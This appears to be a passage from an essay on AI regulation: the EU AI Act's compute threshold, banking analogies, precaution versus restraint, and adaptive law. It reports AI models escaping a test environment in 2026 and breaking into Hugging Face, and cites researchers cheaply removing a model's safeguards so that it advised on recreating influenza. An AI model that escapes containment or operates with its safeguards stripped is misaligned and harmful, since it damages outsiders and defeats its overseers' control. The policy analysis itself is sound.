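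AI can help a regulator a good deal with narrower tasks. Sunstein (2023) argues in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* that algorithms improve on people in many repeated judgements, such as bail decisions, because they reduce both bias and random variation. AI can also help search records. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, more than any agency could hire people to read. Hayek assumed that a central office could receive local knowledge only as statistics, which is less true when the office can search millions of documents in full. But Anthropic's first, smaller search, which also relied on AI, missed the January incident.

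### Hayek on officials' discretion

Hayek favored fixed rules, which is a problem for critics who cite him against fixed rules for AI. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he argued that governments should be bound by general rules announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use their powers and plan accordingly. He objected to officials deciding case by case. He also wrote that banning certain poisonous substances, or requiring special precautions in their use, was fully compatible with a competitive economy.

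Hayek's reasoning is a problem for agile regulation. An official who adjusts requirements every few months must keep learning what each company is doing and how the market has responded, and Hayek thought a central office would lack this knowledge. A regulator who sets one general limit and leaves it alone needs less of it. Some economists defend simple rules for banks on similar grounds. Frequent adjustment also gives officials more discretion and companies more reason to lobby them.

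Advocates of adaptive regulation can fairly answer that a general rule can be wrong, and that keeping a wrong rule stable only makes the harm predictable. Hayek didn't want law to stay fixed either. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, written in the 1970s, he praised the way judges develop the common law, one dispute at a time, by applying principles that people already accept. Law adapts slowly this way, and courts rely on the people in each dispute to bring the relevant facts. Hayek's view supports Ruhl and Dickinson, who would leave more to the common law, more than it supports anyone who wants regulators free to revise their requirements as they learn.

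## How narrow categories miss effects that cross them

A regulator can know the facts and act in time but still miss a harm because the harm falls outside the rule. Critics of AI regulation expect this to happen often because companies use the same few models in many products, industries and countries.

Sometimes a rule's categories are too narrow. A toy safety law covers a doll with a chatbot inside it, but not the same chatbot on a child's phone. Regulators' authority also has limits. A banking regulator can examine the software a bank uses to judge loan applicants, but it can't tell landlords how to use the same software to screen tenants, and it has little power over a bank abroad.

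Regulators can also define harm too narrowly, as one product injuring one person. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same hiring software, and it always scores a given applicant the same way, the chance is 1 in 5. A regulator who tested the five employers separately would find a 20% error rate in both cases.

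### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, as the maker stated it in the instructions and advertising. Grading exams, for example, counted as high-risk, while most other uses faced few requirements or none. The draft defined AI broadly so that a new technique would not put a product outside the law.

OpenAI had not built ChatGPT for any one of these purposes. The same model can grade an exam, suggest a diagnosis and write a limerick. Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that it therefore moves between risk levels depending on how people use it. The draft could still have covered a company that built an exam-grading service on the model, but that company couldn't see how OpenAI had trained the model or fix a fault in it. OpenAI could do both, though its product might not have counted as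 high-risk under the draft.

Legislators had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a text that largely exempted the makers of general-purpose systems. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, it agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to these systems. Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. The French, German and Italian governments resisted binding rules for these models that autumn. In December, negotiators settled on basic duties for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk".

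The final Act added the new chapter but kept the list of high-risk purposes, which applies to hiring software whichever model it uses. Schrepel therefore slightly overstates the change by describing it as a replacement of the law's architecture. Schrepel's claim that the change was possible only because the EU had not yet adopted the Act is also a little too strong, because the EU later amended the Act to ban sexual deepfakes in about a year. Still, a single ban is much easier to add than a new chapter with its own regulator, and it was lucky that the EU had not yet adopted the Act.

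### What the computing threshold catches

For the new chapter, legislators needed a way to identify the riskiest models without considering their purpose, and they chose training computation. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its maker shows otherwise.

A common estimate of training computation is

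C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to learn from it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23. That is above 10^23, the level at which the European Commission treats a model that generates language as general-purpose, but about thirty times too low for systemic risk. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

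The threshold was meant to cover only the most advanced models. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that training at that level cost tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies were making such models. Computation is also much easier to measure than danger. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the Act's preamble, developers are expected to know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning.

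But the threshold counts only the computation developers use before release, and a model can use more while it answers. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest with one attempt per problem. It solved 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. All three results came from the same trained model, so a rule based on its training would treat them alike.

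Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, weakens the threshold further. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, beat o1-mini on several tests.

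Under the Act's preamble, computation spent on making synthetic training data counts towards the total. That helps little, because producing the answers takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model that gives them. The Commission's guidelines deal with part of the problem by counting a smaller version of a large model as general-purpose if the larger one was (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A similar test for systemic risk would be harder to apply to a company that trains on a competitor's answers, since the company may not know how much computation the competitor used.

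Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. The damage an agent can do depends partly on which accounts it can open and how many copies are working together, and the training figure measures neither. It also doesn't show how agents will affect one another, as they did in the pricing experiment described earlier. Schrepel cites work by Yousefi and colleagues on how an agent may also go beyond the purpose its maker declared. That would again undermine the Act's older categories.

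The threshold is only a default, however. A company can try to show that its model is safe despite exceeding it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. These powers could close most of the gaps, provided someone tells the Commission that a small model has become dangerous.

### Tests that reach the outside world

The AI Act is also product law. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) compares it in this respect with laws in South Korea and Vietnam. The Act's duties mostly begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that.

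In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed intrusions the same month. Both cases raise the question of whether the exemption still applies once a test affects somebody else's computers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies for information, was still assessing their replies in early December, and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

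Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays opposing positions from a Euronews report on whether the EU AI Act applies to development and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says it "very clearly doesn't apply" and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* supports this view by pointing out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

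The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. This is hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything before release, unless the exemption is narrower than it looks.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests a narrower reading of the exemption in Article 2(8). A company that uses an unreleased system for its own work may already have put it into service, in which case the exemption would no longer apply. This could matter in the Hugging Face case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems that a company develops and uses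 solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it by comparison with the EU's chemicals law, which counts research as scientific only under "controlled conditions". A test that a model escapes from would not seem to qualify, but Pistillo regards both the comparison and the wider question as open.

*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But that wording seems to describe planned trials outside a laboratory, and these incidents were unplanned. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

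Legislators could close this gap with one sentence that ends the exemption when a system under test reaches computers outside the test. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of advanced models. So a fixed rule can cover unreleased models if legislators think to include them.

### Supervising banks one at a time

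Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly asked whether each bank was safe by itself. They required every bank to fund a certain share of its assets with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

A simplified example shows what this left out. A bank with £100 million in assets and £8 million in capital just meets an 8% requirement. If it loses £2 million, it has £98 million in assets and £6 million in capital, or about 6.1%. To get back to 8% without raising new capital, it has to sell £23 million of assets, leaving £75 million. One bank can do this safely, but if every bank holds similar assets and sells at once, prices fall, each bank loses more, and they all have to sell again. The rule that makes each bank safer can therefore deepen a crisis when all of them follow it.

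Risk also moved to places that bank supervisors weren't watching. A unit of the insurance group AIG had sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on roughly $500 billion of debt. European banks bought most of this protection because it let them hold less capital. American state regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies but not this unit, and the federal agency responsible for the whole group specialised in savings banks. In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG with an $85 billion loan because its failure would have hurt banks around the world.

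Governments then created bodies to watch the whole financial system, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Supervisors now require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. They can also make banks build up a capital buffer in good years and let them use it in bad ones, as Britain did in March 2020. Bank lending held up that spring, but governments were also guaranteeing loans, so it's hard to tell how much the buffer helped.

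A wider view has not prevented every crisis. In 2018, the Bank of England pointed out that British pension funds were using borrowed money to increase their holdings of government bonds. When bond prices fell in September 2022, the funds had to sell bonds quickly to raise cash. This pushed prices down further, so the Bank bought £19 billion of bonds. Knowing about the risk had not been enough to prevent the crisis, partly because other regulators were responsible for the funds.

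The new supervisors have had trouble with size thresholds too. In 2018 the US Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically subjecting banks to stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and officials used emergency powers to protect all its depositors because they feared the panic would spread. A training threshold for AI can go wrong in the same way, because it measures size rather than the connections that the harm depends on.

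In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from research onwards, as well as regulating its applications. Their argument resembles the case for supervising the financial system. They describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues accept that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. But rules for hospital or hiring software would not have covered this model.

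The financial reforms added supervision of the financial system as a whole and made many of the existing rules for individual banks stricter. Finance therefore supports the criticism that narrow rules miss things, but gives little support to the conclusion that governments should give up fixed rules.

### How firms move risk elsewhere

People subject to a rule also react to it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) calls the resulting dangers "reactive" risks, such as circumvention and backlash. It recommends that regulators prepare to cope with these reactions as well as try to prevent harm.

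The economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek measured one reaction in British banking. Between 1998 and 2007, British regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank they supervised. They supervised foreign banks' subsidiaries but not foreign banks' branches, whose home countries set their capital requirements. When regulators raised the requirements, the banks they supervised lent less. The foreign branches lent more, which made up for about a third of the reduction.

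That is a large leak, but about two thirds of the effect remained. If this is typical, risk shifting is a reason to expect less from a rule and to watch what happens just outside it. The share that leaks could be quite different for AI. Factories are hard to move, but a developer can train a model in another country or keep it for internal use. It can also split a task among several models that each stay below the threshold. But a company that wants European customers has to put a model on the EU market, and the Act covers models on that market wherever developers trained them.

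### Broader rules and their costs

Lawmakers can avoid many of these gaps by writing broader rules. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to keep workers safe as far as is reasonably practicable, and that duty covers machines invented since. Other laws define an offence by its effect, so a law against unauthorised access to computers can apply whether or not the intruder's software is on the market. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But such laws often require the defendant to have acted knowingly, so a company whose model escaped by accident may have a defence.

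Schrepel replies that broad wording helps only while the law's basic framework still makes sense. Judges can stretch a definition to cover a new kind of exam-grading software, but in Schrepel's view they could not have interpreted a general-purpose model into a scheme based on the assumption that every system has a purpose. The 2021 draft is good evidence for this, because its drafters deliberately used broad language and still had to add a chapter.

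But the reply works better against broad categories than against broad duties. The draft failed because it tied developers' duties to a declared purpose. A duty to take reasonable care assumes much less about the technology, so a new invention is less likely to contradict its assumptions. The systemic-risk chapter already imposes a similar duty. It requires providers to assess and reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't list every way a model might cause them.

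Broad duties are harder to follow and enforce, as Schrepel also notes. A factory owner can measure whether the air meets the asbestos limit, but a developer can't check in the same way whether it has reduced systemic risk enough. Broad definitions also cover people the drafters weren't worried about. In February 2025 the Commission had to publish guidance explaining that the AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes basic data processing and some simple prediction software. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out such questions, but a small firm may drop the product instead.

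Sector regulators know what reasonable care means in their own fields, but a health regulator can't inspect every model that hospitals use, and it won't see the same fault appearing in banks and schools. Under the AI Act, national authorities do most of the work of overseeing particular uses, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models. How well the Act covers problems that involve both will depend on how readily these bodies share what they find.

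## Opposite policies drawn from the same premise

Writers who agree that AI is a complex adaptive system disagree about how governments should respond to it. Some want officials to act before the evidence is complete, and others want them to hold back and learn from experience. The premise alone can't support both positions, so each side must be adding other assumptions to it.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

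Kolt and colleagues set out three principles. Governments should be able to act early and on a large scale. They should also keep adjusting their measures as information arrives, and accept a lower standard of evidence for AI systems that have the properties of complex systems.

Kolt and colleagues explain the first principle with the example of a pandemic. Closing a border works best before the virus has crossed it, which is also when officials know least about it. A year later, officials know far more, but closing the border achieves little. The case for drastic action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues expect something similar with AI faults that spread quickly, such as a flaw in a widely used share-trading tool. They think automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own risks, because human inspectors might not keep up with so many users.

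On the second principle, they note that the main American, European and Chinese frameworks for AI can all change, but none specifies what information should prompt a change. They don't count this omission as a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. But the omission leaves much to officials' judgement.

The third principle matters most in practice. If a company is still testing whether its model will do dangerous things and the interim results look bad, Kolt and colleagues would let a regulator tighten safety standards without waiting for the final results or for a study of how likely the harm is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports them, warning that calls for better evidence can become token gestures that stall policy.

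This is a form of the precautionary principle, the view that authorities may act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. A well-known statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Critics tend to attack a stronger version. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, describes the principle as holding back innovations until their creators prove that they will not cause any theoretical harm, which nobody could do. Kolt and colleagues ask for much less, and mainly for risks likely to spread fast and exponentially.

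### When waiting costs more than acting

Kolt and colleagues argue that for such risks, the costs of delay are often "multiplicative", while the costs of early action are often "linear and additive". They give no figures, but an invented example illustrates the argument.

Suppose a suspected fault in an AI system has done 1 unit of harm, and the total will double every month if the fault is real. After six months it reaches 2^6 = 64, so waiting adds 63 units. Early action costs 10 units whether or not the fault is real. If *p* is the chance that it is real, early action pays when

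63p > 10, or p > 10/63 ≈ 16%

So it can make sense to act against a danger that probably doesn't exist. The example assumes that early action stops the harm completely, and that after six months the government learns whether the danger is real and can stop the harm at no further cost. If late action also costs 10, waiting costs 74p and acting now costs 10 + p, which lowers the break-even chance to about 14%.

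Other assumptions matter much more. If early action works only with probability *s*, and delay adds *D* units of harm, acting early is worthwhile when p × s × D > 10. In the table, late action carries no burden of its own.

| Assumption | Harm added by waiting | Early action pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm doubles every month | 63 | 16% |
| Same, but early action works half the time | 63 | 32% |
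| Harm doubles every two months | 7 | never pays |
| Harm grows by 1 unit a month | 6 | never pays |
| Harm doubles every month and the wait is a year | 4,095 | 0.2% |

With linear growth, early action isn't worth 10 units even if the fault is certainly real. (If late action also costs 10, early action becomes worthwhile once the probability of a real fault exceeds about 63%.) A regulator can't easily tell from early figures which kind of growth it faces. After one month the total is 2 in both cases, and after two months it is 4 with exponential growth and 3 with linear growth. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that forecasters underestimated solar power for over a decade, repeatedly expecting growth to level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

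Not every harm from AI spreads like a virus. A biased hiring program does more damage as more employers buy it, but its sales are unlikely to double every month for long. The argument fits better where software copies itself or where one failure sets off others. Kolt and colleagues accept that it is weaker for systems with few connections.

Early action may also cost more than they suggest. Extra safeguards on one model might be cheap, but lockdowns, which they use as a comparison, were enormously expensive. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell points out that the gains from a new technology can grow exponentially too. If early action in the example also held back a benefit that would have doubled every month from 1, its cost would rise from 10 to 73, and it would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. The dispute is therefore partly about which costs compound,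 which complexity theory doesn't settle in general.

Acting on low probabilities is also politically difficult. If a regulator acts whenever the chance of harm reaches 16%, about five in six of its borderline interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary. The public would mostly see false alarms, even though the regulator would be following the right policy.

### Firebreaks and manual overrides

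Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024), in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, try to avoid the problem of prediction. They wrote the paper for the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, which did not endorse their views. They object to the EU's approach because sorting AI systems by risk assumes somebody can know the risks.

Their main proposal is to separate AI systems from one another, much as foresters cut firebreaks before they know where a fire will start. The partitions would apply to every system, however safe it seemed. Developers would run AI programs in isolated environments, and governments would discourage globally integrated AI. In critical infrastructure, people could stop or redirect an AI system by hand, and several qualified people would have to approve any high-risk action.

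Companies would also have to undergo regular audits, report incidents and publish factsheets on how they trained their models. The law would settle in advance who is liable when a system fails, so that developers have something to lose. A specialist regulator would keep a national register of algorithms and adjust its requirements as it learned.

Sanyal and colleagues take financial markets as their model because markets are a complex adaptive system that regulators have long managed. Traders must put up money as security, companies publish audited accounts, and exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. Sanyal and colleagues say this approach has proved effective over decades of turmoil, though the 2008 financial crisis weakens that claim. They concede that markets have no equivalent of an AI that improves itself.

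Trading halts have a mixed record. During the crash of May 2010, prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. But China introduced halts for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended them after they closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Traders who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it came, and China's securities regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect". Something similar could happen with AI if companies or agents learned where the limits were.

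Partitions also don't help when the same fault is already on both sides. If two hospitals run the same model in separate environments, a mistake can't spread from one to the other, but the model may make the same mistake in both. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 likewise reached millions of computers directly from the company. To limit such failures, regulators would need staged updates or a variety of models as well as partitions.

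Despite the talk of agility, a ban on connecting certain systems and a requirement for a manual override are both fixed rules. Sanyal and colleagues in effect deny that fixed rules fail on complex adaptive systems, and prefer rules that work without a forecast. But partitioning systems everywhere makes sense only if large failures are bad enough to justify giving up the benefits of connection even where the danger is slight.

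They also need a capable regulator that people can trust. Sanyal and colleagues justify their wariness of secretive state control by treating a laboratory leak in Wuhan as the likely origin of Covid-19. Scientists still dispute that origin, and the example is weak evidence about how governments should regulate AI.

### Waiting and learning from experience

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) starts from the same unpredictability and recommends restraint. Howell separates risk, where people can estimate the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. Managing risk doesn't prevent harms nobody could have foreseen, so Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns.

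Howell contrasts AI with a new medicine. A medicine's risks fall mostly on the people who take it, and trials show roughly what dose is safe. Nobody knows all the ways a general AI model could be used or who might suffer as a result, so precautions may block something useful or guard against a danger that never existed. Worse, a new law can make people believe the problem is under control.

Howell supports some rules. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) favours rules for particular applications over general rules for all AI. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, in which Howell criticised European and American rules for addressing specific uses and ignoring the ecosystem around them. The two positions are consistent only if narrow rules are the best a government can do and it should stop presenting them as a guarantee of safety.

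As evidence that waiting is tolerable, Howell told Pethokoukis that Stanford researchers had counted only 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny number given how many people used it. The count is fair evidence that everyday use wasn't causing frequent, visible disasters. But such counts include only harm that somebody notices and reports, and job applicants often don't know that software has treated them unfairly.

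The count is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose a disaster that would cause 100,000 units of harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The average harm is 100 units a year, yet the first ten years have a 99% chance of passing without a disaster.

Howell adds that developers have their own reasons to avoid releasing something harmful. They do, but those reasons are weaker when the victims aren't customers. In the 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and other companies, models that were still in testing harmed outsiders.

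Thierer makes the case for restraint more broadly. Governments should normally allow new AI products, then deal with harm through the courts, product recalls, consumer law and voluntary codes. Engineers improve designs by finding out how they fail, and a government that forbids the early attempts loses those lessons. Rules written in advance also miss failures that nobody expected. (Dickinson reaches a similar conclusion from the strengths of general law, so one needn't accept the premise about complexity to favour restraint.)

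Learning by trial and error works only when people can notice, survive and correct the mistakes, as they can with most software faults. A company that finds its chatbot giving wrong refund advice can fix it within days, and imposing strict rules before release might have cost more than the errors did.

Thierer would reserve the most extreme precautions for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He accepts the precautionary principle for autonomous weapons, and thinks it may already be justified for some police profiling software. In other cases, he wants critics to show the danger with a cost-benefit analysis.

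Thierer therefore agrees with Kolt and colleagues that precaution is sometimes right. They disagree about how much of AI warrants it and how much someone must prove to justify it. A model that might help a novice make a virus is the difficult case, because the harm would be catastrophic but critics could hardly prove that it was probable before somebody tried.

### Simple rules for complex settings

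Central bankers have had a similar argument about how to regulate finance. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave the speech *The dog and the frisbee*, which he wrote with the economist Vasileios Madouros. Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out that a physicist would need to know the wind speed and the spin to calculate where a frisbee will land. A dog catches it by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant.

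"The Dog and the Frisbee" argues that regulators should often ignore most of the available information, as a dog does when it catches a frisbee. A detailed model built from few past cases tends to fit accidents of the past as if they were patterns, so it predicts badly. Yet international rules on bank capital grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010, and the number of calculations they required of a large bank rose from fewer than ten to several million.

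They compared two ways of measuring a bank's capital:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

The leverage ratio treats all assets alike. In the risk-weighted ratio, each type of asset has a weight, which is low for assets that regulators consider safe.

Haldane and Madouros examined end-2006 data on about 100 of the world's largest banks. In the crisis that followed, 37 failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of these 37 had not differed significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

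The result reversed when they studied about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. There the risk-weighted ratio helped to predict failure, but the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. They suggest that small banks may be simple enough for a detailed measure to work, or that the leverage ratio may have become less useful because American regulators already enforced one, which encouraged banks to buy riskier assets. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang found that among 417 banks that failed between 2008 and 2012, the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

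Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, extended the work to 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. A rule that flagged every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15% would have caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. The rule is useful but far from precise, and they chose the cut-off using the same banks. They also note that the risk-weighted figures came from the first international rules, which had only a few categories of risk. The test therefore compared a simple measure with a fairly simple one and couldn't show how the later, much more elaborate rules would have performed.

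Simple rules are also easy to game. The Roosevelt Institute's *Why Banking Leverage Requirements Are Not Enough* explains that a bank can take more risk without changing its leverage ratio. For example, a bank with £5 million in capital and £100 million in government bonds with a risk weight of 20% has a leverage ratio of 5% and a risk-weighted ratio of 25%. If it exchanges those bonds for £100 million of riskier ones with a risk weight of 100%, its risk-weighted ratio falls to 5%, but its leverage ratio stays at 5%.

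Aikman and colleagues reply that banks also game complicated rules, and that regulators find this harder to spot than the gaming of simple ones. Several simple measures together are harder to game than one. Aikman and colleagues, like Haldane and Madouros, would keep risk-weighted requirements alongside the leverage ratio.

For AI, Haldane and Madouros's argument is the most direct challenge to the claim that a complex system needs complex or constantly changing regulation. Like Hayek, they treat ignorance as a reason for simpler rules. But they could test their rule against dozens of bank failures, and AI regulators have no comparable record. Like a leverage ratio, the EU's threshold for training computation is a simple rule that can be gamed, because developers can make a more capable model while staying below it.

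Haldane and Madouros also wanted fewer, more experienced supervisors with more room for judgement, because people learn good rules of thumb through practice. They worried that bank supervisors had rarely worked through a full financial cycle of 20 to 30 years. Nobody has supervised general-purpose AI models for even a quarter of that time.

### What the premise leaves open

All these writers accept that officials can't forecast AI's effects in detail. That is a good reason to distrust rules that depend on such forecasts, and to collect information while people use the technology. Both Kolt and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues, for instance, would make companies report incidents. But the premise gives little guidance on when to intervene or how strictly. New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* itself asks whether complexity thinking can identify specific governance tools.

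The choice depends partly on how bad the worst plausible outcome is. Someone who mainly expects chatbots to give bad advice can accept a few years of errors in exchange for better products. Someone who thinks AI could help cause a pandemic will want action even if the probability of harm is much lower. Neither view follows from calling AI complex, and of the five properties Kolt and colleagues describe, tail risk has the least measurement to support it.

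Which policy follows also depends on what people can undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has extra value when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming. That counts against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because no company can recall them. It also counts against a ban that would be hard to lift. Britain, for example, took 31 years to drop its requirement that someone walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. A temporary pause or a testing requirement carries less of both risks. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that governments should keep their future options open rather than leave AI to the market.

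Even a reversible measure requires some trust in whoever controls it. Kolt and colleagues would give officials power to act on partial evidence, while Thierer fears that officials will keep adding restrictions until little gets built. Officials can also remove restrictions. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave American agencies considerable discretion and required some companies to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

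## Laws that schedule their own revision

Legislators can decide in advance when and how a law will change, instead of leaving that to a later government or waiting for a scandal. This is the idea behind adaptive regulation, which its designers expect to revise as evidence arrives. Occasional amendments alone don't make a law adaptive, since nearly every law has them.

### A loop with four steps

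Adaptive regulation is a loop in which officials monitor a rule's effects, something triggers a review, somebody amends the rule, and an institution learns from the result. Suppose a law makes companies test their hiring software for bias once a year and send the results to a regulator. If more than 5% of products fail, the regulator must open a review, and it may then require a test every six months. A year later, the regulator checks whether fewer products fail and publishes the finding for whoever revises the rule next.

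For the monitoring step, legislators can require companies to report incidents or a regulator to publish figures. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) also counts the AI Act's codes of practice, regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing among the tools that help regulators learn.

The simplest trigger is a review clause, which requires officials to re-examine a rule by a set date but lets them leave it unchanged. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, for example, expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A numerical trigger ties the rule to a measurement, as the Netherlands does by linking its state pension age to life expectancy. When legislators can't agree, a rule with a review clause stays in force, while a rule with a sunset clause expires, so its opponents only have to prevent a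 vote on renewal.

A new statute can change any part of a law, but passing one takes time. EU legislators therefore let the European Commission change non-essential parts of a law by delegated act. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use delegated acts to add uses to the high-risk list, remove them, or change the computing threshold. The EU's 2026 amendments restate the safeguards on this power. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can revoke the power. The Commission can also adopt implementing acts, which set uniform rules for applying a law but can't change its text.

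Legislators can also write a general requirement and leave the details to technical standards, which standards bodies can update without a parliamentary vote. This works only if those bodies produce the standards, and the standards for the AI Act were late.

Frequent reviews achieve little if amendment is slow. If important developments come at random times and officials review a rule every *n* years, the next review comes on average *n*/2 years after a development. If the amendment then takes *a* years:

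average delay = n/2 + a

The AI Act took 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force. If amendments took as long, the average delay would be 5.3 years with reviews every four years and 3.8 years with annual reviews. The 2026 amendments took about 0.7 years. At that pace, the average delay would be 2.7 years even with reviews every four years.

### How eight EU laws score

Schrepel examined how much of this loop the EU has built into eight digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024: the AI Act, two laws on data sharing, two on large online platforms, and one each on computer chips, the digital resilience of financial firms, and the cybersecurity of products. Schrepel assessed each law against fourteen criteria, which follow the four steps.

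| Step | Criteria | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duty to collect data; real-time monitoring; machine-readable reports | About three quarters of the laws require data collection, but only one requires real-time monitoring |
| Trigger | Defined indicators; review timetable; whether review is mandatory | Most laws set reviews every three to five years, but only two define indicators |
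| Amendment | Procedure; powers short of new legislation; which parts can change; whether rules can become both stricter and looser | Most laws leave every part open to revision, but core changes need new legislation |
| Learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; consultation; impact assessment | Only the Commission can start a revision, in all eight laws |

The Digital Services Act is the one law with real-time monitoring, and only very large platforms and search engines are subject to it. They must give regulators access to data through a software interface. Most of the other laws rely on annual reports or on incident reports that companies file within a day or a few days. In the Network Law Review, Schrepel counts two laws that require machine-readable reports, which officials can analyse in bulk without reading each one. The product cybersecurity law won't have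 its first review until 2030.

Schrepel calls the Commission's monopoly a single point of failure. A national authority that sees a rule failing can only tell the Commission and wait. The EU's treaties reserve nearly all legislative proposals to the Commission, so the monopoly extends beyond digital law. But legislators could let national governments force a review, even if only the Commission could propose changes to the law afterward.

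The AI Act does comparatively well. The Commission must review its bans and its list of high-risk uses every year, and most other parts every four years. Schrepel considers this arguably unprecedented in EU digital law. The Act also set up an advisory forum of outside groups, the AI Office, and a board of member states' representatives that can recommend changes. It requires more consultation than most of the other laws.

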